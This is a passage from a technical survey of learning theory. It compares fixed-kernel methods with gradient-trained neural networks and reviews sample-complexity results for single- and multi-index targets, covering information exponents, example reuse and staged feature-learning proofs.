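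A dimension-counting argument gives a lower bound at finite d. The predictor combines n functions K(·, x_i), whose degree-k parts span at most n of the B dimensions. Because the inputs are uniform, this subspace has no preferred orientation, so on average it captures at most a fraction n/B of a degree-k target's variance, even with the best coefficients. For the cubic in 1,000 dimensions, a million examples capture at most 0.6%, and capturing half takes at least 84 million.

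The argument requires a kernel that is fixed before training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends a formula by Pedro Domingos that sums the tangent-kernel equation over the whole training of any smooth model. In this sense every such network resembles a kernel method, but its tangent kernel K_t changes during training in a way that depends on the labels. Once the neurons have turned towards u, K_t is no longer rotation-invariant and the bound no longer applies.

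### Width runs into the same limit

Even with unlimited data, a linearised network of finite width cannot fit polynomials of high degree. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the tangent features of a two-layer network with between d^k and d^(k+1) neurons fit polynomials up to degree k + 1. A component of degree k needs about d^k trained weights, and each hidden neuron has d weights, so the cubic in 1,000 dimensions needs about a million neurons. The random features model keeps the hidden weights fixed and trains only the output weights, so it needs about a billion neurons.

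In simulations in 30 and 50 dimensions, the linearised network did no better than a constant prediction when the target was the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates. A network with hidden weights chosen by hand along the coordinate axes had a much lower error, so good networks of moderate width exist for this target. The simulations did not test whether gradient descent finds them.

### A single neuron

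If the target is a single neuron, gradient descent provably does better than the kernel. Song Mei, Yu Bai and Andrea Montanari showed in 2016 that, under some technical conditions on the nonlinearity, gradient descent on one neuron with the same nonlinearity as the target reaches an error of order (d log d)/n once n is at least a constant times d log d. The kernel's error stays above a positive constant if n grows like any fixed power of d, unless the nonlinearity is a polynomial. The comparison favours the neuron because the trained model has the same form as the target. The theorem does not cover a wide network trained on the same data.

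For a ReLU neuron, the kernel's remaining error can be computed from the size of each polynomial component:

| Sample size | Share of the target's variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Between d and d² | 27% |
| Between d² and d⁴ | 3.3% |
| Between d⁴ and d⁶ | 1.4% |

Increasing the number of examples to d³ does not improve the kernel's fit, because ReLU has no component of degree three. In 1,000 dimensions, the kernel needs somewhat more than a million examples to explain about 97% of the variance, and about 10¹² for the next improvement. A kernel can therefore learn a rough version of this neuron from a moderate number of examples, and the separation matters mainly at high accuracy.

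*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that approximating a ReLU neuron with random features can require a number of features, or coefficients of a size, exponential in d. This holds for Gaussian inputs, a neuron with a weight vector of length d³ and a suitable bias, and a squared error below a small constant (1/50 in the paper). The features may come from a random network of any depth. A second version allows any features, including the functions K(·, x_i), but holds only for some weight vector rather than for all of them.

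The proof combines about 6d² ReLU neurons into a function that oscillates like a sine wave along one direction. If the direction is random, this wave has an exponentially small correlation with any fixed function. Combinations of fixed features with moderate coefficients therefore cannot approximate the wave, so they must also fail to approximate at least one of its neurons.

The exponential requirement comes partly from the scale of the target. A neuron with weights of length d³ has a squared output of order d⁶ or more, so an error of 1/50 is very small by comparison. If the neuron is rescaled to have weights of length 1, the equivalent error is of order 1/d⁶. For a fixed error on the rescaled neuron, the requirement in the results of Ghorbani and colleagues is only a power of d. The theorem also concerns approximation and does not bound the number of examples. Yehudai and Shamir cite earlier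 proofs that gradient descent learns a single neuron. Most of these proofs leave out the bias, which Yehudai and Shamir do not expect to be a real obstacle.

### Fewer examples for the best regularised network

For noisy XOR, the tangent kernel needs at least order d² examples. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, compared the kernel with the network that minimises the logistic loss plus a very small penalty on the squared weights. The network's test error is at most of order √(d/n), so order d examples are enough for any fixed error. In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, 10³ examples are enough for the network, while the kernel needs at least 10⁶.

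The network does better because four neurons compute the label exactly. Before scaling, the label equals |x_1| − |x_2|, and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU neurons pointing in opposite directions. These four neurons do not depend on the noise coordinates. The penalty favours networks with small weights and a large margin, which generalise well. The kernel has to combine infinitely many random features, most of which respond mainly to the noise.

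The smaller sample size applies to the global minimiser, which gradient descent might not find. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches the global minimum in polynomially many steps, but only for infinitely wide networks and under smoothness conditions that exclude ReLU. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, doubt that training finds such solutions in general. They trained two-layer networks on 5,000 examples of a degree-six polynomial that depends on 6 of 40 coordinates. Even after they searched extensively over network sizes, learning rates and weight penalties, stochastic gradient descent did not find weights as small as those they could construct by hand.

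### A separation that includes training

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a separation in which stochastic gradient descent itself attains the better result. Their network is residual and has three layers: the output of the second hidden layer is added to that of the first. The target has the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)),

where F is a simple base signal, G builds a more complicated signal from it, and α is small. Learning F alone leaves an error of order α². For any distribution of inputs, training the network reaches an error of about α⁴, so it must also learn most of G(F(x)).

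The first hidden layer learns an approximation of F, which the second uses as input to learn G. Both layers have to train together, because if the first trained alone and then stayed fixed, it would leave an error of order α that the second might be unable to correct.

In the lower bound, F is linear and G is a polynomial of constant degree k. The network needs N examples, with N of order d/α⁸, to reach an error of α^3.9. A kernel method with N^(k/2) examples (N² for k = 4) still has an error above α² on at least 99% of the targets in the class. This holds for every kernel fixed before the target is known, whether or not it is rotation-invariant.

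The result applies only to a limited range of α. A suitable kernel can learn the whole target from order d^k examples, so N^(k/2) cannot exceed that order. Ignoring constants, this requires d to be at least 1/α⁸. For α = 0.1, the input would need 10⁸ dimensions.

The separations differ most in what they establish about training:

| Result | Limit for fixed features | Better alternative | Does gradient descent provably attain it? |
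|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, single neuron | Constant error at any fixed power of d | d log d examples | Yes, when training one neuron of the same type |
| Yehudai and Shamir | Exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients | One neuron | In earlier proofs, mostly without a bias |
| Wei and colleagues | Order d² examples | Order d examples | Only at infinite width, with added noise and a smooth nonlinearity |
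| Allen-Zhu and Li | Error above α² with N^(k/2) examples | Error α^3.9 with N examples | Yes |

### When kernels do well

Kernels come close to neural networks on some image data sets, which seems to contradict these bounds. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this by the shape of real data. In their model, the target depends only on d₀ signal directions, and the inputs vary more along these directions than along the others. If the variance of each signal coordinate is r² times that of a noise coordinate, the kernel behaves as if the input dimension were

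d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

About d_eff^k examples are then enough to learn a component of degree k. For d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, equal variances give d_eff = 1,024, and a cubic target needs on the order of 10⁹ examples. If the signal coordinates have 64 times the variance of the others, d_eff falls to 16 and the requirement falls to about 4,000. The kernel then does about as well as it would if the 16 directions had been specified in advance. This requires the inputs to be concentrated in a few directions and the target to depend on those same directions.

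They tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. Most of the variation in such images is in the low spatial frequencies, which also carry most of the information about the label. On the original images, a two-layer network, its linearised versions and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracy. When noise in the high frequencies made the inputs vary more evenly in all directions, the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network when noise replaced the low frequencies. In simulations with 1,024 dimensions and 16 signal directions, the network's error also rose as the inputs varied more evenly, but more slowly than the kernel's.

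*Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into numerical predictions. For a rotation-invariant kernel, it approximates the eigenfunctions by Hermite polynomials (the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data) in the principal directions of the inputs. The eigenvalue of a polynomial of degree k is a constant c_k times the product of the variances of the directions involved, where a direction that appears as a cubic counts three times. With unit-length inputs spread evenly over 1,000 directions, each variance is 0.001, so a cubic along one direction has an eigenvalue of order 10⁻⁹. If that direction carried a tenth of the total variance, the eigenvalue would be of order 10⁻³, a million times larger.

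The approximation has been proved for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases, and it works well on real images. It predicts test error against sample size on ImageNet, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-5m (an enlarged version of CIFAR-10) from the covariance of the inputs and a polynomial decomposition of the target. Fully connected networks that learn features learned the polynomials of CIFAR-5m in the order the kernel theory predicts. The kernel can therefore indicate which parts of a target are easy for a network, even when it overstates how many examples the hard parts need.

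### How far practical networks are from the kernel regime

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tests whether networks meet the conditions of a kernel-regime proof for natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient using curvature. The proof requires the smallest eigenvalue λ of the kernel matrix on the training inputs to be positive. It also requires the matrix of output gradients to change by at most √λ/6 in spectral norm within a certain distance of the initial weights. The paper checks the second condition at random points at that distance.

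| Network | Data | Smallest eigenvalue | Gradients stable enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU, width up to 10⁷ | 16 points in 2 dimensions | Rises sharply near width 500 | No, at any width |
| ReLU with 3 or 5 layers | The same 16 points | Rises sharply near width 500 | No, at any width tested |
| WideResNet with 10 layers | 400 CIFAR-10 images | Positive even at small widths | No, by many orders of magnitude |

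For the WideResNet, a convolutional residual network, stability got worse with more training images. These failures do not prove that the networks learn features, because the conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and training may not pass through the random points. The first data set is also a hard case because its 16 points, after scaling to unit length, lie on a quarter circle. The closest two are usually less than 0.01 radians apart, which makes the smallest eigenvalue tiny.

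The movement of the weights is more direct evidence. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of image classification tasks and compared the final weights with the initial ones. They used the initialisation scaling under which the kernel regime should appear as width grows. The relative change in the weights approached zero with increasing width in two-layer networks, as the kernel theory predicts, but stayed large in WideResNets even at widths beyond those used in practice. More recently, Guo and colleagues tracked the tangent kernel during training and found that it became increasingly aligned with the class labels across several architectures, which a fixed kernel could not do.

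### What the bounds imply for guarantees based on a fixed kernel

The lower bounds do not affect guarantees about training error. A wide enough network in the kernel regime fits a million examples of the cubic in 1,000 dimensions, just as it would fit random labels, but its predictions on new inputs are hardly better than always outputting zero.

Guarantees on test error remain correct, but their rates in n can omit a large dependence on d. The cubic lies in the RKHS of a suitable smooth network's kernel, so the optimal rate n^(−1/2) applies to it. But its eigenvalue is of order d⁻³, so its squared RKHS norm is of order d³. With this norm included, the bound on the excess risk becomes small only when n is well above d³, which agrees with the lower bound.

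The width these theorems require grows even faster with d than the number of examples does. Kernel gradient descent fits the cubic only once the training time ηT reaches order d³. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the squared gap between a smooth deep network and its kernel is at most of order d(ηT)⁴/m, so this bound is small only when each layer has about d¹³ neurons, or 10³⁹ for d = 1,000. A tighter bound on the gap could reduce the required width, but the kernel would still need as many examples.

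The margin proofs have the same limit. For noisy XOR, their upper bound on the number of examples needed matches the kernel's lower bound of order d², up to logarithmic factors. Fewer examples can suffice only if the inputs already favour the relevant directions or if training changes the kernel.

Leaving the kernel regime removes this obstacle, but one must still prove that gradient descent moves the weights towards the right directions. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general result of this kind for multi-index targets. Later work proved that gradient descent finds the directions for several classes of index models, with fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs.

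## Proofs that the first layer finds the relevant directions

Proofs outside the kernel regime usually divide training into two stages. In the first, gradient descent changes only the hidden weights, until each neuron's weight vector lies mostly in the span of the target's r relevant directions. The second stage trains only the output weights. The network's output is linear in these weights, so this stage is a convex problem, in effect kernel regression in r dimensions instead of the input's d. A polynomial of degree p in r variables has on the order of r^p coefficients, so the number of examples needed to fit it depends mainly on r and p.

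The first stage is the difficult one because the random initial weights do not favour the hidden subspace. Unless stated otherwise, the inputs below are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and sample sizes omit constants.

### The information exponent

For a single-index target g(u·x), the difficulty of finding u depends on the shape of g. The relevant description of g is its expansion in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution and begin with

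h_1(z) = z, h_2(z) = z² − 1, h_3(z) = z³ − 3z, h_4(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent, which for these targets is the degree of the lowest non-constant Hermite term in g. Since z³ equals h_3 + 3h_1, its information exponent is 1, while z³ − 3z equals h_3 and has exponent 3. ReLU has exponent 1, and z² and |z| have exponent 2.

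Ben Arous and colleagues trained a single neuron with the same nonlinearity g as the target. They used one-pass stochastic gradient descent, also called online gradient descent. The weight vector w keeps unit length, and its overlap with the target direction, s = w·u, measures progress. At a random start, s is of order 1/√d, or about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. If g has information exponent k, the overlap converges to 1 with about

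- d examples for k = 1,
- d log d examples for k = 2,
- d^(k−1) examples for k ≥ 3,

up to a factor of about (log d)². With substantially fewer examples, the overlap stays near zero throughout.

A short calculation explains the power k − 1. The loss averaged over the data depends on w only through s, and near s = 0 it falls by an amount proportional to s^k. With a learning rate of η/d, each step therefore raises s by about (η/d)s^(k−1). For k ≥ 3, s takes about d^(k/2)/η steps to grow from 1/√d to a constant. Each step also adds a random error of order η/d, and after T steps these errors add up to about η√T/d. This total must stay below the initial overlap 1/√d, so η can be at most √(d/T). Substituting the largest allowed η into the number of steps gives T of order d^(k−1).

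For the cubic z³ − 3z in 1,000 dimensions, this is about 10⁶ examples, compared with 10⁹ for a rotation-invariant kernel. For k ≥ 2, the initial search uses nearly all the examples. Once the overlap reaches any fixed positive value, on the order of d more examples are enough for any k. In simulations in 3,000 dimensions, neurons that started with an overlap of 0.5 converged about equally fast for z² and z³ − 3z.

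The theorem assumes a positive initial overlap, which a random start has half the time. For odd k, a neuron that starts with negative overlap moves towards zero overlap. The average gradient also pushes the overlap towards zero if the lowest-degree Hermite coefficients of the neuron's nonlinearity and g have opposite signs. In another example by Ben Arous and colleagues, the coefficients have the same sign in degree two but opposite signs in degree four, and the overlap stops at about 0.71. Proofs for whole networks avoid these failures by using many neurons with different signs or biases.

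The information exponent also limits other correlational methods, which learn about the data only through averages of the form y·h(x), where y is the label and h is any function of the input. The gradient of the squared loss has this form while the network's output is close to zero. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025), smoothing the loss reduces the number of examples that online gradient descent needs to d^(k/2) for k ≥ 2, which is the best rate for correlational methods.

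### What one large gradient step can extract

In 2022, Jimmy Ba and colleagues studied a single large gradient step on the hidden weights when width, sample size and dimension grow in proportion. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, restate the result. The first gradient is approximately a matrix of rank one, and it moves every neuron along the same vector,

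β = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

This vector estimates the linear part of the target. It points partly towards u if the information exponent is 1, and has almost no overlap with u if the exponent is higher. For a target with several relevant directions, one step finds only a single combination of them.

With more data, one step can find the whole subspace. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved this for polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions. They use a two-layer ReLU network with coupled initialisation and train it as follows:

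1. Subtract an estimated constant and linear function from the labels.
2. Take one gradient step on the hidden weights, with a learning rate of about √d and enough weight decay to erase the initial weights. The new weights are then a multiple of the gradient.
3. Draw new random biases and train only the output weights, with a penalty on their size.

Because the network's output starts at zero, the gradient for a neuron with unit weight vector w is proportional to the average of f*(x) x over the inputs that activate it, where f* is the target after step 1. Damian and colleagues expand this average as

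Hw/√(2π) + terms of order 1/d,

where H is the target's Hessian averaged over all inputs. The target does not change in directions outside the hidden subspace, so Hw always lies inside it. If H has rank r, different neurons receive different vectors Hw, and together these span the subspace.

The vector Hw has length of order 1/√d, because a random w has only a small component in the hidden subspace. The measured gradient averages n vectors of length about √d, which leaves a random error of length √(d/n). Hw is longer than this error only when n is above d². With order d examples, only a linear part of the target would be detectable.

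Up to logarithms, the theorem requires n ≥ d²rκ², where κ is large if H is weak in some relevant direction. The excess absolute error is then at most of order

√(d r^p κ^(2p)/n) + √(r^p κ^(2p)/m) + n^(−1/4).

The required width m therefore depends on r and κ but not on d, apart from logarithmic factors. For a degree-four polynomial that depends on only two directions in a 1,000-dimensional input space, the main sample requirement d²r is 2 million, whereas a fixed kernel needs on the order of 10¹² examples. The learned features also transfer to other polynomials in the same directions. Fitting one of degree p takes only about r^p new examples, because training can skip the first stage.

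Damian and colleagues tested the staged procedure on a target that depends on only one of ten input dimensions, with its variance split equally between a quadratic and a quartic part. The procedure reached almost zero excess error with 100 neurons. Random features and the linearised network learned only the quadratic part, leaving half the variance unexplained.

The assumption that H has rank r excludes the cubic z³ − 3z, whose second derivative averages to zero. Damian and colleagues show that correlational methods need some assumption of this kind. The functions h_p(u·x) and h_p(v·x) have correlation (u·v)^p after normalisation, and a very large number of directions can be nearly orthogonal to each other. An average of y·h(x) then contains almost no information about which direction is correct. This suggests that at least d^(p/2) examples are necessary, but the number is heuristic because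 the proof allows worst-case errors in the averages, whereas sampling errors are random.

The subspace can be found without training a network. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, fit a fixed kernel to inputs with random ±1 coordinates. They compute the gradient of the fitted function at every training input and average the outer products of these gradients with themselves. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix recover the hidden subspace from slightly more than d^q examples if the target's components up to degree q involve all relevant directions and the subspace is not concentrated on a few coordinates. For a target with quadratic and sextic parts in the same directions, slightly more than d² examples are enough to recover the subspace, although the kernel would need about d⁶ to predict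 well.

### Staircases

Some directions become easier to find once the network has learned others. Take inputs with independent ±1 coordinates and the target

x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.

When the target is x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, the network can find x_1 from the linear term. Once it has found x_1, the product x_1x_2 acts like a linear term in x_2, and the network can then find x_3 in the same way. When the target is x_1x_2x_3 alone, no coordinate can be detected without considering all three together.

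Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz turned this into a condition they called the merged-staircase property, which holds when the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. In 2022 they proved that this condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning with order d examples, in a mean-field setting where the hidden weights start at zero. To cover larger jumps, they later defined a target's leap complexity, or leap, as the largest number of new coordinates that any term adds, under the ordering that makes this number smallest. The leap is 1 for the staircase above, 2 for x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 and 3 for x_1x_2x_3. According to *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), order d^L examples are enough for a target with leap L.

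Starting the hidden weights at zero makes the staircase condition stricter than it needs to be. The XOR target x_1x_2 fails the condition, but as Damian and colleagues point out, two-layer networks can learn noisy XOR from a number of examples linear in d. With random initial weights, each neuron starts with small components along x_1 and x_2, which training can amplify.

### Reusing examples transforms the labels

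The correlational lower bounds apply to algorithms that use labels only in averages of y·h(x). Averages of y²·h(x) or y³·h(x) may reveal directions that are hard to detect from y itself. For the cubic y = z³ − 3z, with z = u·x, the label has no correlation with z or with z² − 1. But the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36, and the average of y³z is 324. Cubing the label gives it a linear part, which lowers its information exponent from 3 to 1.

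The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent obtainable by transforming the label. For even functions it is at least 2, because no transformation of an even function has a linear part. For every polynomial it is at most 2.

| g(z) | Information exponent | Online gradient descent | Generative exponent | Examples with suitable reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | d | 1 | d |
| z² | 2 | d log d | 2 | d |
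| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 2 | d |

The sample sizes in the last column omit logarithmic factors. Taking two gradient steps on the same example is enough to reach them, without transforming the labels by hand. Yatin Dandi and colleagues used this in 2024 to prove that order d examples and a fixed number of steps suffice when the generative exponent is 1. In the same year, Jason Lee, Kazusato Oko, Taiji Suzuki and Denny Wu proved that reusing examples makes it possible to learn any single-index polynomial from order d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

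Tsiolis and colleagues write out the mechanism. For a neuron w with nonlinearity σ, a first step with learning rate η on the example (x, y) adds about ηyσ′(w·x)x to w. Since ‖x‖² is close to d, the neuron's pre-activation on this same example changes from w·x to approximately

w·x + ηd yσ′(w·x).

The label is now inside the nonlinearity. The second gradient is y times σ′ at this new value, times x, and its Taylor expansion is

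[yσ′(w·x) + ηd y²σ″(w·x)σ′(w·x) + ...] x.

The further terms contain y³ and higher powers. These powers would not appear with a fresh example, because the shift would involve the old label instead of the new one.

The higher powers help only if ηd is large enough. For the cubic and a suitable σ, the number of examples needed is of order min(d², d/(ηd)²), up to logarithms. In 1,000 dimensions this is about 10³ for ηd = 1 and 10⁵ for ηd = 0.1. Below ηd ≈ 0.03, reusing examples gives no improvement over online gradient descent, which needs 10⁶. This dependence on ηd may explain why the best upper bounds for gradient flow on a fixed data set still involve the information exponent, even though gradient flow reuses every example continually.

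Repeated steps on the hidden weights can produce powers of the label y. Tsiolis and colleagues also prove that updating the output weight and then the hidden weights on the same example introduces y². In a simulation with the cubic in 50 dimensions, the number of examples needed stayed constant until the output layer's learning rate passed a threshold, then fell roughly as the inverse square of that rate.

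Moniri and Hassani found the same effect in networks whose width is proportional to d and n. Let β·x_i be the prediction of the linear estimate from the first step. A second step adds new directions of the form

(1/n) Σ_i y_i (β·x_i)^q x_i, with q = 1, 2, ...

If the second step reuses the batch, example i has already contributed to β, so β·x_i contains the term (d/n)y_i. For q = 2, the sum therefore contains y_i³, which reveals the direction of the cubic. With a fresh batch, the second step does not find any direction whose component in the target has information exponent above 1.

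If the learning rates are of order m^a in the first step and m^b in the second, with a and b below 1/2, the number of these directions that appear is b/(1/2 − a), rounded down and limited by the degree of the nonlinearity. Moniri and Hassani simulated the cubic with 20,000 neurons, 14,000 dimensions and 40,000 examples, using a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, which gives two new directions. With the reused batch, the second singular vector of the weight matrix aligned with the target direction, whereas with a fresh batch no singular vector did. The theorems describe the weights after two steps as all sizes go to infinity, so they do not bound the test error at a given width.

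### Several directions from nearly d examples

Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a staged proof to show that a two-layer network learns a broad class of multi-index polynomials, which depend on several directions of the input. Training takes d^(1+o(1)) examples and d^(2+o(1)) time, where d is the input dimension and o(1) tends to zero as d grows. Both are close to the minimum for any method, because the subspace spanned by the directions has order d unknown coordinates and reading d examples of dimension d takes d² operations.

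The improvement over the d² examples of Damian and colleagues comes from taking several steps in the first stage. The network again starts with zero output, now with very small hidden weights, and uses a nonlinearity that looks like a parabola near zero, with σ′(0) = 0 and σ″(0) = 1. As long as the weights and the output remain small, the neurons do not influence each other. With suitable weight decay, each step replaces a neuron's weight vector w by a multiple of Sw, where

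S = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i x_i x_iᵀ

and ℓ_i is the derivative of the loss on example i at prediction zero. Repeated multiplication by a matrix is known as power iteration, and it turns a vector towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

With unlimited data, S would have nonzero eigenvalues only in the hidden subspace. Scale them so that the largest is 1 and the smallest is 1/κ. Sampling noise adds eigenvalues of size up to about √(d/n) in all other directions. After T steps, the noise in w has shrunk to about (d/n)^(T/2) times the initial length of w. A random vector has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so the weakest relevant direction contributes κ^(−T)/√d. It exceeds the noise when

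n ≥ κ² d^(1+1/T).

For T = 1, this is the d² requirement of a single step. Each additional step brings the exponent of d closer to 1.

Training for too long causes a different failure. The strongest direction grows by a factor of κ relative to the weakest at every step, so all the neurons eventually point the same way. The estimated eigenvectors are also slightly wrong, and errors from the strong directions can hide the weak one. To prevent this, the proof requires n of order d log d · T²κ^(2T). The theorem requires n to be at least on the order of the sum of the two terms.

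Zhang and colleagues used the target x_1² + ½x_2² in experiments, up to scaling. With squared loss and centred labels, κ = 2. In 1,000 dimensions, the terms are as follows, with constants dropped:

| Steps T | To suppress the noise | To keep the weak direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000,000 | 28,000 | 4.0 million |
| 2 | 126,000 | 442,000 | 570,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 4.0 million | 4.0 million |
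| 4 | 22,000 | 28 million | 28 million |

Two steps are best here, but the best number grows with d like √(log d / log κ), so no fixed number of steps achieves the near-optimal rate.

In the second stage, the network receives new random biases and a fresh data set, and gradient descent fits the output weights. The test error is at most of order

κ^(4pT) (log d)^(4p+1) (1/√m + 1/√n)

for nonlinearities whose combinations represent powers of z exactly, and somewhat larger for others.

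The "nearly d examples" requirement includes factors that are large at realistic sizes. In a million dimensions, the best choice is again two steps, and the formula gives about 5 × 10⁹ examples, or 5,000 per dimension. A single step would require 4 × 10¹². The width in Zhang and colleagues' near-optimal result grows more slowly than any power of d, but it is still about 10²⁹ neurons for the same quadratic target in 1,000 dimensions. In their experiment, a network with four neurons learned this target. They trained both layers together with the Adam optimiser, and the exponent α in the required sample size d^α fell towards 1 as the dimension grew.

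### What the near-optimal theorem assumes

The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and a polynomial target whose degree and number of directions stay fixed as d grows. Gaussian inputs ensure that S has no systematic signal outside the hidden subspace. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that other distributions would also work if the projections onto the relevant directions are approximately Gaussian.

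The nonlinearity must be smooth with zero slope at zero, which excludes ReLU in the first stage. Combinations of the nonlinearity must also approximate every power of z. The loss must be convex in the prediction with a bounded second derivative, and the labels must be centred so that the ℓ_i average to zero. The initial weights must be tiny. The layers must be trained one at a time, with separate data for the two stages and the number of first-stage steps chosen in advance.

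The most restrictive condition is that the infinite-data version of S has full rank on the hidden subspace, so that second-order information reveals every relevant direction at once. Whether this holds depends on the loss, which determines how ℓ_i transforms the label. With squared loss, ℓ_i is proportional to y_i, and S contains the same information as the average Hessian H, which is zero for the target h_4(x_1) + h_4(x_2). The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, makes S nonzero by limiting the influence of large labels.

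Zhang and colleagues tested this with four neurons in 200 to 500 dimensions. With squared loss, no neuron found a relevant direction even with 80 examples per dimension. With Huber loss, about 20 examples per dimension were enough for the best neuron to align with a relevant direction.

The full-rank condition also excludes generative staircases, in which no transformation of the label reveals some direction until others are known. Running power iteration for longer does not recover these directions, because a direction missing from S is also missing from every power of S. The analogous spectral algorithms can handle such targets by finding directions in sequence, using the known ones to search for the next. It is an open question whether neural networks can be proved to do the same.

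### Training without separate stages

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) analyse ordinary gradient descent on a single data set, without resetting the biases midway. They use a smooth two-layer network with fixed output weights, let n and d grow in proportion, and ask which ratios n/d allow the network to find the relevant directions.

A direction is called easy if, roughly, some transformation of the label correlates linearly with it, possibly after other directions are known. The remaining directions are hard. For example, if the target is a generic symmetric function of z_1 and z_2, the sum z_1 + z_2 is easy and the difference z_1 − z_2 is hard, because exchanging z_1 and z_2 changes the sign of the difference but leaves the label the same.

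Gradient descent can find the easy directions in a fixed number of steps, but Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of steps is enough to find the hard ones, however large the ratio n/d. The network can still overfit the training data during these steps. Whether gradient descent can find the hard directions later depends on the Hessian of the training loss. When n/d is above a threshold, but not below it, the Hessian develops an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard subspace. Moving along this eigenvector lowers the loss.

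For the target (u·x)² and a single neuron with the smooth GELU nonlinearity and Huber loss, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension. Simulations in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions agree with this prediction. The best spectral method needs 0.5 examples per dimension. The network needs more because its loss and nonlinearity weight the examples suboptimally.

The threshold also gives an explanation of grokking, in which test performance improves long after the network has begun to fit its training data. In a simulation with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell at first while the test loss hardly changed. Later the neuron turned towards u, and the gap between the two losses closed.

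Montanari and Wang prove the statement about the Hessian, but they only hypothesise, with support from simulations, that gradient descent then follows the negative direction and learns the hard features. The required time grows with log d, and their method can track only a fixed number of steps. Even if the hypothesis holds, it would establish only weak recovery, meaning an overlap with some of the hard directions that stays above some positive constant. Zhang and colleagues recover the whole subspace and bound the test error, but they modify the training procedure and give less precise sample sizes.

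In 2023, Margalit Glasgow gave a complete proof with standard training for one specific target, the XOR label −x_1x_2 on inputs with random ±1 coordinates. Both layers of a ReLU network are trained at the same time with minibatch stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss. The test error tends to zero with d examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the tangent kernel needs order d² on the closely related noisy XOR distribution. While the network's output is still small, the neurons evolve almost independently and some of them find the relevant directions. These neurons then grow, and training keeps the four groups of neurons needed for XOR in balance. The proof relies on the symmetry of XOR and does not extend directly to general multi-index targets.

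### Nonlinear features and a third layer

A target can have a simple hidden structure even if it depends on many directions. For example, g(xᵀAx) depends on the input only through the single number xᵀAx. But when the matrix A involves all d coordinates, the hidden subspace is the whole input space, so the two-layer results above offer no advantage.

Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee proved in 2023 that three-layer networks can learn such features. In their setting, as Moniri and Hassani describe it, the first layer stays random and the second takes one gradient step. Let φ(x) be the outputs of the random first layer. The step moves the second layer's weights along Σ_i y_iφ(x_i), so their response to a new input x contains

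Σ_i y_i φ(x_i)·φ(x),

which is a kernel estimate of the target. With a moderate number of examples, this estimate captures mainly the target's quadratic part. If A spreads over many directions, xᵀAx is approximately Gaussian, and the quadratic part of g(xᵀAx) is close to a multiple of xᵀAx itself, provided that g has information exponent 1. The final layer then only has to fit g in one dimension.

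This takes about d⁴ examples. Zihao Wang, Nichani and Lee later reduced the requirement to d², and to d^k for a broad class of features of degree k. If g has degree q, a kernel method needs about d^(kq) examples, so for a cubic function of a quadratic feature it needs about d⁶ rather than d². Nichani, Damian and Lee also constructed a function that gradient descent learns efficiently with three layers but that no two-layer network of moderate size can represent accurately.

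Depth can also help in learning a single linear direction. Tsiolis and colleagues extend their alternating updates to a sparsely connected network with D layers, updating the layers one at a time on the same example, from the output backwards. The gradient for the first layer then contains powers of the label up to y^D, so a deeper network can use more transformations of the label. The general result depends on hard-to-check conditions on the composed nonlinearities. They verify these conditions for a three-layer network with σ(z) = z² and targets whose third power has a positive second Hermite coefficient. Such a network learns to align with these targets from order d examples, up to logarithms.

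## Proofs that follow the distribution of neurons

Most staged proofs keep the network's output close to zero while the first layer trains, so the neurons hardly affect one another. In ordinary training, every neuron affects the output, and therefore the error used to update all the others. Mean-field theory accounts for this interaction. It replaces the m weight vectors with a probability distribution over weight vectors, derives how training changes this distribution at infinite width, and then bounds how far a finite network departs from it.

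### A convex loss and a restricted motion

Take a two-layer network with output scaling 1/m and all output weights equal to 1:

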